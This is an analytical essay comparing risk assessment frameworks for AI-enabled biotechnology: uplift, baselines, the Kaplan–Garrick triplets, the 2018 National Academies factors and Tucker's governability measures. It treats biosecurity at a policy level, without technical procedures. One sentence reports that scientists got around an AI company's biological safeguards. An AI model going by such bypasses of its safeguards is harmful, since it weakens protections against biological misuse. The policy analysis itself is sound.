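# Risk assessment frameworks for combined AI and biotechnology: criteria, strengths and limits

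## What AI changes in biotechnology, and what counts as a risk

A risk assessment framework is a fixed set of questions, factors and rules that lets different assessors judge risks in a comparable way. Frameworks for AI and biotechnology have to cover both technologies together, because AI systems now help people plan, design and carry out biological work. Specialists call this combination convergence, and it can do things that neither technology does alone. Governments need these assessments to decide which research to fund or forbid, and AI developers need them to decide what safeguards a new model requires.

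Biotechnology is the deliberate use and modification of living systems to make things such as medicines, crops and industrial enzymes. Nearly all of it is benign, but it is also "dual use", meaning that the knowledge and tools that serve beneficial purposes can serve harmful ones too. The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) argues that restricting biology physically, as states restrict nuclear material, would be futile because biological know-how and equipment are spread across universities and companies all over the world. It also concludes that legitimate research cannot be defined categorically in advance. Research therefore has to be judged case by case, and risk assessment frameworks exist to make those judgements more systematic.

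### Two kinds of AI system

A general-purpose model is an AI model that handles many kinds of tasks, including ones in biology. The most familiar type is the large language model, which developers train on enormous amounts of text and most people use as a chatbot. A student whose yeast culture has stopped growing can describe the problem to one and get a list of likely causes and a sensible order for checking them.

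A biological AI tool is a narrower kind of model, trained on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, to predict or design molecules, sequences or biological functions. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. *The convergence of AI and synthetic biology*, by Groff-Vindman, Trump and colleagues, describes how structural biologists used to work out these shapes with laborious methods like X-ray crystallography, which could not determine the shapes of many proteins. AlphaFold2 has predicted structures for all known human proteins.

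Language models and biological tools raise different concerns. Carter, Wheeler and colleagues (2023) interviewed more than 30 specialists for *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences*, a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation. In their account, language models mainly increase the number of capable people, because they give people with little training explanations and guidance that used to require a teacher. Biological tools mainly extend what experts can achieve, because they can propose molecules not found in nature. An assessor therefore has to consider that language models lead to more attempts, with more beginners making mistakes, and that biological tools lead to outcomes, good or bad, that nobody could have produced before.

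The split was never clean, though. In 2023 language models were most reliable on methods that others had already described well, and biological tools needed a specialist to operate them. Each kind of system can remove the other's limit. A language model that operates a design tool for the user offers both novelty and ease of use. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) already cited a step in that direction, CRISPR-GPT, a language model that designs gene-editing experiments. General-purpose models have become much better at reasoning since either work was written.

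Assessors use the term "uplift" for how much better a person performs with an AI system than with other available means. The baseline is the situation without the AI system, and only the difference from it is attributable to AI. The baseline already carries some risk, since biological harm is possible without AI, even for non-experts, as CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, stresses.

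### From a digital design to a living thing

Biological engineers work in a loop called the design–build–test–learn cycle. Suppose a team wants an enzyme for a detergent that cleans in cold water.

- **Design.** The team settles on an idea and works out a candidate sequence. A language model can survey the literature and suggest approaches; a biological AI tool can propose the sequences. In drug discovery, the National Academies committee noted, such tools generate thousands of candidate molecules in days, a job that would probably take researchers years.
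- **Build.** Someone makes the physical thing. A supplier synthesises the DNA, and laboratory staff put it into a microbe that produces the enzyme. AI can help to optimise the genetic construct, but from here on the work needs materials and equipment.
- **Test.** The team measures whether the enzyme works in cold water. Robots can run many such measurements in parallel, and software can analyse the results.
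- **Learn.** The team feeds the measurements back into its models and starts again with a better design.

Biological systems vary and models make mistakes, so a project usually needs many rounds before the product performs as intended.

Work before the build stage produces only information. CSET describes AI-enabled designs as digital predictions that cause no physical harm until someone produces them. The Congressional Research Service, in *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), adds that a design must be physically synthesized and evaluated before anyone knows whether it has practical use.

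U.S. rules also distinguish between describing a dangerous agent computationally and planning to make it. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) exempts purely computational research from its prohibitions unless a listed foreign country, institution or person of concern is involved. The prohibitions apply, however, once a project plans to create the dangerous agent that the computation describes. A second policy, which the White House released in November 2026, requires recipients of federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers that check both the customer and the sequence. The Congressional Research Service points out that this policy puts the duties on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on AI model developers.

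However, a file that harms nobody today can still be shared, and someone else can build from it later. The federal policy therefore includes "information hazards", roughly dangers that come from knowledge getting out, among the harms research might cause.

Laboratory automation makes the build stage easier, so assessors can take less reassurance from its difficulty. In a cloud laboratory, customers order experiments over the internet and robots carry them out. In a closed-loop laboratory, AI also chooses the next experiment based on the last result. The EBRC's *Security Considerations at the Intersection of Engineering Biology and Artificial Intelligence* (2023) identifies closed-loop laboratories as a distinct security concern, alongside biological design and language models. Groff-Vindman and colleagues describe an early example, BioAutomata, which uses AI to guide each step of the cycle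 for engineering microbes, with limited human supervision.

Expert opinion on how far laboratory work has been automated has changed quickly. Carter and colleagues wrote in 2023 that scientists could automate only parts of the work with living systems. In 2025, the National Academies committee still called the fully self-driving laboratory a future capability, because existing facilities were specialised, expensive and dependent on much human input. By November 2026, the Congressional Research Service was describing autonomous laboratories already in use that run experiments with little or no active human participation.

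AI agents also shift skilled work from trained scientists to software and equipment. An agent is an AI system that carries out a chain of actions towards a goal. It might search the literature, run a design tool and then write the instructions for laboratory robots. Money, materials and the supplier's willingness to serve the customer remain barriers, which is why suppliers' checks matter so much.

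### Hazard, threat, vulnerability and risk

Risk analysts distinguish between "hazard" and "risk", which are nearly interchangeable in everyday speech. Much of their usage goes back to *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981). A hazard is a source of danger, as the ocean is whether or not anyone sails on it. Risk also includes the likelihood that the hazard causes actual harm, so crossing the ocean is very risky in a rowboat but much less so in a liner. Safeguards such as the liner can make a risk small but can't eliminate it.

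Deliberate misuse calls for two more terms. A threat is a person or group with the intent and the means to do harm. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets a hazard or threat cause harm, such as an unlocked freezer or a supplier who does not check customers. In September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, the AI company Anthropic reported that people had got around the biological safeguards on its models. They were working scientists, and the company did not assert that they intended harm. The report therefore showed a vulnerability but did not identify a threat. Counting the episode as an attempted attack would overstate the risk, but dismissing it would ignore the possibility that someone who does intend harm could find the same weakness.

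For risk itself Kaplan and Garrick proposed a definition built on three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? What are the consequences if it happens? Each answer to the first question is a scenario, and the analyst attaches a probability and a measure of damage to it. Risk is the whole set of these triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability, xᵢ its consequence and N the number of scenarios. Take the probabilities away and what remains, a list of scenarios with their damage, is the hazard.

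Kaplan and Garrick thought the shorter formula many people prefer, risk equals probability times consequence, was misleading because it can give very different risks the same value. Suppose one scenario has a 1-in-1,000 chance of harming 10 people, and another has a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of harming 10,000. The expected number of people harmed is 0.01 in both cases, yet a health ministry would prepare for them quite differently. Kaplan and Garrick proposed instead that the analyst sort the scenarios from mild to severe and, for each level of damage, add up the probabilities of all scenarios at least that bad. The resulting curve shows how likely each level of damage is to be reached or exceeded, which an average does not show.

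Two further points in their paper apply directly to new technology. Critics of reactor safety studies had objected that no list of scenarios is complete, so the real danger lies in whatever the analysts failed to imagine. Kaplan and Garrick conceded the point and added a residual category, "other", with its own probability. This does not identify the missing scenarios, but it makes analysts estimate the chance that they missed some. Kaplan and Garrick also treated probability as a degree of belief, which lets analysts estimate the chance of events that have never happened. The National Academies committee found a distinct lack of empirical data on the biosecurity risks of AI-enabled biological tools, so assessors of AI and biology need to be able to make such estimates.

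Risk scenarios in biology fall under biosafety, the prevention of accidents and unintended releases, or biosecurity, the prevention of deliberate misuse. The federal policy of 2026 draws a similar line, separating "unintentional exposure" from theft, misuse and intentional release. AI affects both categories. Trump, Cummings and colleagues (2026), in *Governing the AI–biotech convergence*, warn that researchers may build AI-designed systems without fully understanding how they work, and so create organisms with properties that nobody predicted, even without intending harm. They treat efficacy, or whether a product does what its makers intended, as a separate concern so that oversight does not confuse an ineffective product with a dangerous one.

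A framework also differs from a model evaluation, which directly tests what an AI model can do. An evaluation might show that a model correctly answers most questions about laboratory troubleshooting, but that is evidence about only one part of a scenario. A framework has to organise the questions that the evaluation leaves open: who would use the answers, what else they would need and how bad the outcome would be.

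### Why two assessments can miss a third risk

Having AI specialists assess the AI and biologists assess the biotechnology, then adding the results, can understate the combined effect. In a hypothetical example, a beginner trying to make a useful enzyme has a 10% chance of getting the design right and an independent 10% chance of getting the laboratory work right, so the project succeeds 1% of the time. An AI assessor finds that a model raises the chance of a good design to 50%, which raises overall success to 5% if the laboratory work is unchanged. A biotechnology assessor finds that an automated laboratory raises the chance of good laboratory work to 50%, which also raises overall success to 5% if the design is unchanged. Adding the two gains gives an increase of eight percentage points. But a beginner with both tools succeeds 25% of the time, an increase of 24 points, so the separate assessments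 miss two-thirds of the increase.

The same arithmetic applies to a harmful project, where missing a scenario can be worse than misjudging its probability. The AI assessor may stop after noting that the model only produces text, and the biotechnology assessor after noting that the laboratory serves only experts who know what to order. Neither then considers that the model could write the order for a non-expert, so no one estimates the probability of that scenario. Combining AI and biotechnology does not always multiply the danger. For example, a supplier's check that stops dangerous orders works whether a person or a model wrote the order.

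*Bio Plus X* (Brockmann, Bauer and Boulanin, 2019), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), was an early attempt to study combinations of technologies systematically. It paired biology with AI, robotics and 3D printing, and treated convergence as a spectrum in which technologies overlap to different degrees and need not merge. Brockmann and colleagues found that all three pairings shared the same problems: they could automate steps that used to need skilled people, they exposed digital data to theft or tampering, and they were hard to control because private companies drive them and much of the technology moves as files. But they held that the expertise required still stopped most actors.

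Their sharpest observation was that treaties and other governance instruments interact with each other much less than the technologies they cover. However, studying technologies in pairs leaves little room for the three-way case in which AI directs robots that do the biology. Autonomous laboratories have since made that case practical.

### From lists of experiments to whole technologies

Oversight of biology began with lists. *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), known as the Fink report, proposed advance review for seven classes of "experiments of concern", such as work that would make a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen more transmissible. The committee confined the list to microbes and expected it to grow. American policies on dual-use research followed in 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, and *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes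 the earlier federal system as built around a limited list of regulated pathogens. A list is quick to apply, but it is poorly suited to organisms or methods that nobody has named yet. For that reason, the National Academies' *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018) judged list-based strategies insufficient and set out a framework for comparing capabilities across a whole field. It drew on the Fink report and a 2012 work by Tucker, according to the Pandora Report's *NASEM Report* (2018). The federal policy of July 2026 replaced the earlier ones and announced a shift from a "list-based" to a "risk-based" approach. It still names seven worrying outcomes, most of them similar to those in the Fink report, but no longer ties them to a short list of organisms. To decide whether a project has the potential for one of these outcomes, researchers must now ask whether experts would expect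 it "with a non-trivial likelihood".

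## Criteria for a framework that covers both fields

Replacing a list with a judgement makes the assessor's work harder. Two reviewers will nearly always agree on whether a project involves a listed organism, but they may disagree on how likely a harmful outcome is, and without a shared structure they will struggle to find out why.

Frameworks made for one field alone are only partly useful. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) examined 16 AI risk assessment frameworks that governments, companies and other organisations had published by late 2022. Eleven covered any sector, and the other five dealt with public administration, children or British healthcare. Those that named their guiding principles listed concerns such as human wellbeing, fairness and privacy. These concerns matter a great deal to a hospital buying diagnostic software,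 but assessing them doesn't show how much a design tool adds to biological risk.

The main candidate from biology is the National Academies' 2018 framework. In *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies*, DiEuliis, Imperiale and Berger (2024) judge the framework probably sufficient for new technologies that affect conventional biological agents. They are less sure that it is sufficient for technologies that have no use with such agents and whose misuse would do economic damage.

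### The six criteria from 2020

In *Assessing the risks posed by the convergence of artificial intelligence and biotechnology*, O'Brien and Nelson (2020) argued against examining either field alone, because uncertainties multiply as technologies merge. They identified the criteria an assessment needs, compared three published frameworks and proposed a hybrid.

*Risk of Dual Use Artificial Intelligence in Genetic Engineering* (Syafitri and Mantoro, 2025) lists the hybrid's parameters as democratisation, vulnerability, needed skill and expertise, governability, magnitude of potential consequences, and existing countermeasures. The paper introduces the list with "such as", so it may be incomplete, and does not define the parameters. The explanations that follow are therefore interpretations that draw on other work.

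Democratisation is the spread of an ability beyond the specialists who used to hold it. *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which researchers question a panel of experts over several rounds to see where they agree. The panel named wider access as one of three main drivers of the risk from engineered biological weapons, along with rapid technical progress and falling costs. Many risk frameworks instead assume that only a few well-resourced institutions hold the dangerous capabilities, according to participants in a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises. An assessor who makes that assumption will count the institutes that own a design tool but overlook the thousands of people who can use it through a chatbot.

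Needed skill is a separate criterion from access because people who can obtain a tool may not be able to use it well. Suppose 50,000 people download an enzyme-design program and only 500 can tell a workable design from a useless one. Counting downloads would then overstate the number of capable users a hundredfold. Much of the missing skill is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pick up in the laboratory and rarely write down. The two criteria can also change independently. A free download widens access without changing the skill required, while a language model that explains the program's output also lowers the skill requirement.

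Vulnerability concerns weak points in a technology's surroundings. If two institutes run identical software but only one locks its sample store, an assessor who considers only the software will give both the same risk rating.

Governability is how far laws, institutions, suppliers or technical measures can control a technology. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one whose files people have already copied. A rating based only on what the models can do would not distinguish a mistake the company could correct from a permanent one. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* (2026) uses four dimensions of risk: design capability, access, strength of governance, and clarity about who is liable and who did what. It also gives a reason to look beyond any single safeguard: better screening software improves detection but does not affect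 DNA suppliers outside the system.

To rate the magnitude of consequences, the assessor has to decide which kinds of harm count. The 2018 framework focused on harm to people. A 2020 National Academies study, as DiEuliis and colleagues recount, widened the scope to include economic security and competitiveness. An engineered microbe that ruins industrial fermentation tanks, for example, might never make a person ill, so an assessor who counted only illness would rate its consequences as zero.

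The last of the six, existing countermeasures, covers whatever already prevents or limits harm. The usual mistake is to give a measure credit just because it exists. The United States set up BioWatch to detect biological agents released in its cities, but according to the Federation of American Scientists, naturally occurring microbes kept setting off false alarms, which undermined trust in the system and complicated the response. An analyst who noted only that cities had detectors would have overestimated how much they reduced the risk.

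The list is lopsided by Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk, because only one of the six criteria measures damage and the others mostly affect likelihood. None covers intent. The 2025 National Academies committee declined to call its work a formal risk assessment partly because a formal assessment has to include intent and other factors beyond technical capability.

### What the six leave out

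Eight more criteria are worth adding. Each has support in published work, but the set does not come from any single source.

A framework should cover accidents as well as misuse. CSET's *Anticipating Biological Risk* does so by following two scenarios stage by stage, one with a malicious actor and one with a laboratory accident during legitimate research. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* also names both deliberate and accidental release. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote in 2024 that policymakers have historically underappreciated the risks of routine work by well-intentioned scientists. An assessment that covers only misuse would give a national institute with carefully vetted staff a very low risk score. But if AI helps the institute run ten times as many experiments and the accident rate per experiment stays the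 same, it can expect ten times as many accidents. Intent should be assessed in the misuse scenario, because there the assessor has to say who would want to do the harm.

The framework needs a separate criterion for interaction between technologies, because an assessor can answer all six earlier questions about a language model without mentioning a laboratory. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) calls for "whole-chain risk analysis", which covers the materials, specialised skills and laboratory facilities a harmful project needs, as well as the information a model can provide. Some assessments deliberately cover only part of this chain. An initial framework for AI and biotechnology from MITRE (2024), an American research organisation, covers how AI tools might help someone produce a biological threat, but not how anyone would spread or use it. This narrower scope is reasonable as long as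 readers do not mistake it for an assessment of the whole chain.

Participants in the 2025 meeting wanted assessors to evaluate real-world systems instead of single models, because users link tools into automated workflows and move between models. An assessor who tests only one model may record a refusal and stop there, although a real user would have tried another model.

A framework should also require assessors to state their baseline. Suppose beginners with a model complete 40% of a set of harmless laboratory-planning tasks, while similar beginners with a search engine and a textbook complete 35%. The uplift is five percentage points, so reporting 40% as the model's contribution overstates it eightfold. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* calls for experiments with clear control variables and realistic conditions.

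The Federation of American Scientists gives several reasons why setting a credible baseline is harder than the example suggests. Biological data are uncertain, results vary with geography and environment, and tacit knowledge is difficult to measure. Uplift can also depend on equipment and materials, so advice that is valuable in a well-equipped laboratory may be worthless elsewhere. A baseline of "no AI" is therefore too vague. The assessor has to specify who the people are, what training and equipment they have, and what other sources of help they use. Participants warned against overconfidence in either direction, because impressive output may not translate into real capability and today's obstacles may not last.

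Baselines and ratings also go out of date, so a framework needs a rule for revising them. One participant observed that research shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and tested models created in 2022. A policymaker who relied on it was in effect regulating three-year-old systems. Such delays are a good reason for regulatory frameworks that adapt, which Trump and colleagues favor.

Advances in biology can also make a risk rating out of date. The 2018 framework identified limited knowledge of the microbiome, the community of microbes living in and on the body, as the main obstacle to misusing it. Six years later, DiEuliis and colleagues found that research had removed several of the bottlenecks, but that the short-lived effect of most microbiome treatments could still make them unusable as weapons. Raising the whole rating because one obstacle had been removed would have been a mistake.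 It is better to record which obstacle supports which part of the rating, and to reassess only that part when the obstacle is removed.

A framework should also show how uncertain its ratings are. In *Report launch*, Nelson and Rose of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expect threats to be either overstated or missed without a calibrated understanding. A rating alone doesn't show how much evidence supports it. One assessor may write "moderate" because ten good studies point to a moderate risk, and another because there are no studies and the middle of the scale feels safe. The first rating is enough to justify a decision, but in the second case research is needed first.

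Assessments should also cover benefits, which DiEuliis and colleagues complain have had much less attention than risks in this debate. Omitting them can matter legally, because the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, obliges its members not to hamper peaceful biology. If an assessor recommended that a model refuse all questions about failed cell cultures, this might remove a small risk, but it would also deprive many vaccine researchers of help. A framework that covered only risks would leave out this loss.

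An assessment also needs a link to decisions. Without one, a committee can rate a technology "high concern" and nobody has a duty to act. *From capability uplift to capability governance* (2026) suggests if–then rules, under which an observable development, such as a new laboratory capability, prompts further evaluation. Its examples are not validated thresholds, and they do not prescribe particular decisions. Tucker's 2012 framework goes further, from assessment to options for governance. When a group of experts tried it out in Geneva, some worried that states would see this step as an intrusion on their authority.

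### What a qualitative framework can and cannot do

The remaining criterion is that different assessors should reach comparable results. *Assessing the Risks and Benefits of Advances in Science and Technology* (Bowman, Husbands and colleagues, 2020) treats comparability as a central purpose of any framework. It gives the example of two environmental measures, one that cuts contaminant X by 10% and another that cuts contaminant Y by 25%. The smaller cut could protect more people if X is much more harmful, but only a framework that specifies the effect on public health will show this. Two assessments of AI are similarly hard to compare if one reports test scores and the other reports the number of users.

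A framework that covers both fields can be qualitative, meaning that assessors answer set questions in words or in grades such as low and high instead of numbers. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration developed a framework of this kind so that different reviewers would use a consistent basis for decisions on new drugs. Set questions fix the elements of the problem and the vocabulary, so that people from different fields discuss the same things in the same terms. When two assessors still disagree, they can find out why. In the Geneva trial, some differences came from an unstated assumption about whether the laboratory was rich or poor.

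A quantitative model produces a figure, which many people regard as more objective. Bowman and colleagues are careful to call this a "perception of rigor". Such models need a lot of data and analytical capacity, and when the data are incomplete the result can create unjustified confidence. Suppose a notional project has five independent steps, and experts can say only that each has between a 10% and a 50% chance of success. An analyst who settles on 30% for every step gets

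0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024,

or about 1 in 400. This looks precise, but the experts' own ranges allow anything from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32.

Verbal ratings also have weaknesses. "Unlikely" may mean 1% to one reader and 30% to another, and assessors cannot multiply "medium" by "high" as they could two numbers. Bowman and colleagues concede that less relevant factors can have too much influence on a qualitative assessment if the assessors are careless about method. They propose group discussion, which exposes such factors, though a group may defer to its most confident member.

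On balance, there is a strong case for starting with a qualitative assessment in this field, because there is so little to count. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* states that its framework is not a validated scoring model. Bowman and colleagues see a shared qualitative framework as a possible first step towards more formal assessments, and this order makes sense for AI and biology. Numbers are useful where somebody has measured something, such as how often beginners complete a task with and without a model. Elsewhere, a range that reflects the uncertainty or a sentence of explanation is more useful to the decision-maker than a precise figure with no data behind it.

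### Where the criteria conflict

No framework can fully satisfy all fourteen criteria, because some of them conflict, such as detail and speed. Rating one model on its own against the full list takes 14 judgements. To account for interactions, a panel might have to rate the model in every combination of ten design tools and five types of laboratory, which would take 700. This thoroughness makes the assessment more reliable, but it may be out of date by the time the panel finishes, because the developer may have replaced the model.

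Assessing risk in two stages would partly solve this problem. A quick first pass over a few criteria, such as the skill required and the magnitude of consequences, can identify the combinations that need a full assessment. Bowman and colleagues similarly expect people to spend varying amounts of time and effort on frameworks, and to set some technologies aside to monitor and revisit. A low rating from the first pass could become permanent by default, so first-pass ratings should have an expiry date.

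Openness conflicts with the need to contain hazardous information. Other assessors can check or compare a result only if they can see the evidence, yet a full account of which steps a model makes easier, and for whom, might help someone who wants to do harm. Participants in the 2025 meeting suggested publishing findings for transparency and democratic accountability, and sharing the sensitive details with selected people through protected channels.

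When part of an assessment is withheld, outsiders have to trust what they cannot see. The problem is worse when a company assesses its own product and also chooses what to withhold. But much of an assessment is safe to publish, including the baseline, the kinds of people tested, the rating and the degree of uncertainty, because these seldom help anyone cause harm. Independent assessors with access to the rest can confirm that the public version is fair.

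In the table, "2020" marks the criteria from O'Brien and Nelson, as Syafitri and Mantoro list them, and "synthesis" marks the eight additions.

| Criterion | Question for the analyst | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Democratisation | How many more people can now use this ability? | 2020 |
| Needed skill | What must users still know or be able to do themselves? | 2020 |
| Vulnerability | Which weak points would let harm happen? | 2020 |
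| Governability | Who could control the technology, and by what means? | 2020 |
| Magnitude of consequences | How bad could the outcome be, and which harms count? | 2020 |
| Existing countermeasures | What already limits the harm, and does it work in practice? | 2020 |
| Accidents and misuse | What could go wrong with a hostile actor, and what without one? | Synthesis |
| Interaction | What can the technologies do together that neither does alone? | Synthesis |
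| Stated baseline | What could the same people do without this AI system? | Synthesis |
| Revision | Which developments would change the rating, and when is the next review? | Synthesis |
| Stated uncertainty | How strong is the evidence, and how wide is the plausible range? | Synthesis |
| Benefits | What good would a restriction prevent, and for whom? | Synthesis |
| Link to decisions | Who must do what if the rating is high? | Synthesis |
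| Comparable results | Would another assessor with the same evidence reach a similar rating? | Synthesis |

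## Rating a technology factor by factor

Before chatbots could discuss laboratory work, biosecurity specialists had built qualitative frameworks that divide a technology into factors and have experts rate each one. Tucker (2012) proposed one in *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security* to help governments choose controls for dual-use technologies. In 2018 a National Academies committee published another for the U.S. Department of Defense, which wanted to know which uses of synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms to change what they do, deserved the most concern. Assessors can apply both frameworks to AI tools and get clear answers to some questions, but the frameworks don't cover others.

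### Four factors and fourteen elements

The 2018 committee rated capabilities, although its 2017 interim report had picked out individual technologies for assessment. The members reasoned that a technology poses no inherent harm and that people generally have to combine several before the result warrants concern. The final framework has four factors, with 14 elements in total.

| Factor | Elements | Concern is higher when |
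|---|---|---|
| Usability of the technology | Ease of use; rate of development; barriers to use; synergy with other technologies | Many people can use the tools, and the tools are improving quickly |
| Usability as a weapon | Production and delivery; scope of casualty; predictability of results | The harm would be large and the outcome predictable |
| Requirements of actors | Access to expertise; access to resources; organisational footprint | A few people with ordinary means could manage the work |
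| Potential for mitigation | Deterrence and prevention; recognising an attack; attribution; managing the consequences | Authorities would struggle to prevent, notice, trace or contain the harm |

For the rate of development, the National Academies committee considered how fast a tool improves and how quickly people adopt it. A commercial market tends to speed up improvement. "Barriers to use" covers whatever still limits a capability. For example, a laboratory that becomes able to make long stretches of DNA cheaply gains little if nobody knows which sequences to make. The committee looked hard for such bottlenecks because concern can rise quickly when one disappears.

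Synergy is the element closest to convergence. Gene editing alone makes a chosen change to a gene. If researchers combine it with single-cell sequencing, they can make many random edits in parallel and find out which cells do best under stress. An assessor who rated gene editing and sequencing separately would miss this combined capability.

One element of the weapon factor, the predictability of results, matters especially for AI. The committee reasoned that someone who can reliably model a design on a computer needs less testing, so better prediction increases concern. Developers of biological AI tools are working towards better prediction for legitimate reasons.

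Under the requirements of actors factor, concern is lower when a project needs more expertise, money and staff. Assessors should not infer a group's resources from its size, since one person can be better funded than a team working for a poor state. The committee also treated contact with legitimate researchers as lowering concern. A person who has to ask colleagues or suppliers for help gives them a chance to notice that something is wrong.

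The committee assessed the last factor, mitigation, in less depth. Gathering detailed data on American defences was outside its remit, so it offered its mitigation ratings only as illustrations.

To help other users, the National Academies added an appendix of nearly 80 questions, such as how much hands-on training the work requires and whether cheaper versions of the equipment are becoming available. The questions cover 13 of the 14 elements, leaving out synergy, which assessors would need most when rating AI and biotechnology together.

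### From separate ratings to a ranking

The committee did not give the factors numerical scores or weights. The members took one capability, discussed the elements of one factor, and placed the capability on a line from low to high. They placed a second capability by comparing it with the first, and continued until every capability was on the line. Then they did the same for the other three factors. Each capability appeared as a bar, and a wider bar meant more uncertainty or more variation within the capability.

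One bar was so wide that the committee split the capability in two. The original category combined two kinds of microbe that pose very different technical problems. One half then ended up in the top group of the final ranking and the other in the second-lowest, so a single "medium" rating would have been wrong for both. An assessor who rates "biological AI tools" as one item could easily make the same mistake.

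Next, the members divided each line into five categories from low to high. They did not require "medium" on one factor to mean the same as "medium" on another. They then ranked the capabilities by a holistic judgement, which the factor ratings informed but did not determine. One capability in the top group had concern ratings of high, medium-high, medium and medium-low. These average only 3.5 on a five-point scale, but the committee gave great weight to how usable the technology was. Another capability reached the top group mainly because its novelty would make it hard to counter.

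The final ranking put 12 capabilities into five levels of relative concern, with three in the highest level and one in the lowest. Those near the top mostly relied on tools and knowledge that many people already had. Those in the middle were conceivable but depended on science that did not exist yet, and those in the second-lowest level faced major design problems. The use of gene drives in humans ranked last. A gene drive spreads a genetic change through a population as its members reproduce, so in people it would take many generations.

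The committee had a good reason to avoid a formula: many of the elements overlap, so a simple sum would count some facts several times. If a chatbot reduced the training that a beginner needs, for example, the technology would become easier to use, one barrier to use would shrink, and actors would need less expertise. If each of these three elements were scored on a five-point scale and rose by one point, the total would rise by three points for a single change. The National Academies acknowledged that a numerical version would need a more complex model that accounts for such correlations.

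However, relative ranking cannot detect a rise in risk that affects every project equally. This is a serious weakness for AI, because a general-purpose model may help with many kinds of biological work at once. Suppose three projects have an 8%, a 4% and a 1% chance of success, and a new model doubles all three. The danger has doubled but the order is the same, so an assessor who compares the old and new rankings will find no change.

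The committee suggested an alternative in which assessors score the most worrying capability on each factor 100 and the least worrying 0, then place the rest in between. These scores would show a general increase in danger only if later assessors kept the original capabilities, as they stood at the first assessment, as fixed reference points. If they chose new end points each time, the scores could stay the same even as every capability became more dangerous.

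The committee also considered only what synthetic biology offers, so a capability can rank highly even if an older method would do the same job with less trouble. The committee had heard a presentation about a different approach, used by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The National Academies' *Selected Prior Analyses Used to Inform the Framework* describes how Gryphon first considered whether synthetic biology could produce a given agent at all, and then whether that route had any advantage over the others, which is essentially a comparison with a baseline.

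### Tucker's measures of misuse and control

Tucker, an American expert on chemical and biological disarmament, distinguished a technology's risk of misuse from how well anyone can control it, two things people often conflate. He had contributors assess 14 contemporary technologies under a common set of headings. The headings for risk of misuse were accessibility, ease of misuse, and the magnitude and imminence of the risk. Imminence, or how soon misuse could happen, has no direct counterpart among the fourteen criteria. It is useful because a severe danger 15 years away calls for research and monitoring, while a smaller one that exists today may need a rule this year.

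For governability, the National Academies list five measures from Tucker's framework:

- **Embodiment** is how tangible the technology is. Customs officers can inspect a machine, but a file can cross a border without anyone seeing it.
- **Maturity** is how far development has gone. A prototype in one laboratory gives regulators fewer people to deal with than a product on general sale.
- **Convergence** is the number of technologies that come together to create the new one.
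- **Rate of advance** is how quickly the technology is changing. Rules for this year's version may not suit next year's.
- **International diffusion** is how far the technology has spread between countries. A national law achieves little if most of the suppliers are abroad.

The framework also lists five levels for reducing the risk: the state, the institution, the individual, the product and knowledge. For a DNA synthesiser, the measures might be an export licence, a university's purchasing rules, training for the operator, a lock built into the machine, and limits on publishing its technical details. Going through the levels helps an assessor who would otherwise think only of laws.

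These assessments then feed into a decision tree. The assessor watches for new technologies and rates each one's risk of misuse. If the risk is low, monitoring continues. If it is higher, the assessor examines governability to see which kinds of control could work. The options range from binding law to voluntary guidelines and professional norms, and the assessor weighs their drawbacks against their benefits before recommending a combination. If the technology changes, the assessor starts again.

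If three companies make a piece of laboratory equipment with a moderate risk of misuse, a government can license those companies. Licensing won't work if thousands of hobbyists build the equipment from published plans, and the realistic choices are then probably education and norms within the hobby. The risk of misuse might be the same in both cases, and only the governability measures would show that they need different policies.

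Tucker lists convergence as an attribute of a technology's governability, presumably because a technology that draws on several fields also falls under several regulators and professions. The 2018 committee placed synergy under usability, where a useful combination increases concern about what people could do. Both effects are real, so an assessor who relied on Tucker's placement alone would record that an AI-run laboratory is hard to regulate but might miss that it makes difficult work easier.

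A count is also a crude measure of convergence. Suppose a protein-design program combines three technologies: machine learning, a protein database and cloud computing. Connecting it to laboratory robots would raise the count to four. Adding a voice interface instead would raise it by the same amount, but would hardly affect what users can make. The count also leaves out anything users connect to a technology after its developers build it, which may account for much of the risk.

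### A design tool and a chatbot in both frameworks

A hypothetical protein-design tool is free for anyone to download and run on their own computer. It proposes good sequences, but mostly specialists can make sense of them. A hypothetical chatbot runs on its company's servers. It explains biology in plain language and refuses some requests, but its protein designs are poor.

An assessor using the 2018 framework cannot rate the two products directly and has to choose a capability first. Here, the capability is making an unspecified harmful protein with help from either product. The table entries are illustrative.

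| Framework | Factor or measure | Downloadable design tool | Hosted chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Usability of the technology | High for specialists, low for beginners | High for almost everyone, but for weaker designs |
| 2018 | Usability as a weapon | Depends on the protein, though the tool may make results more predictable | Depends on the protein |
| 2018 | Requirements of actors | Expertise, materials and a laboratory | Less expertise, but the same materials and laboratory |
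| 2018 | Potential for mitigation | Nobody can recall the copies | The company can refuse, monitor and suspend users |
| Tucker | Accessibility | High | High, while the company allows it |
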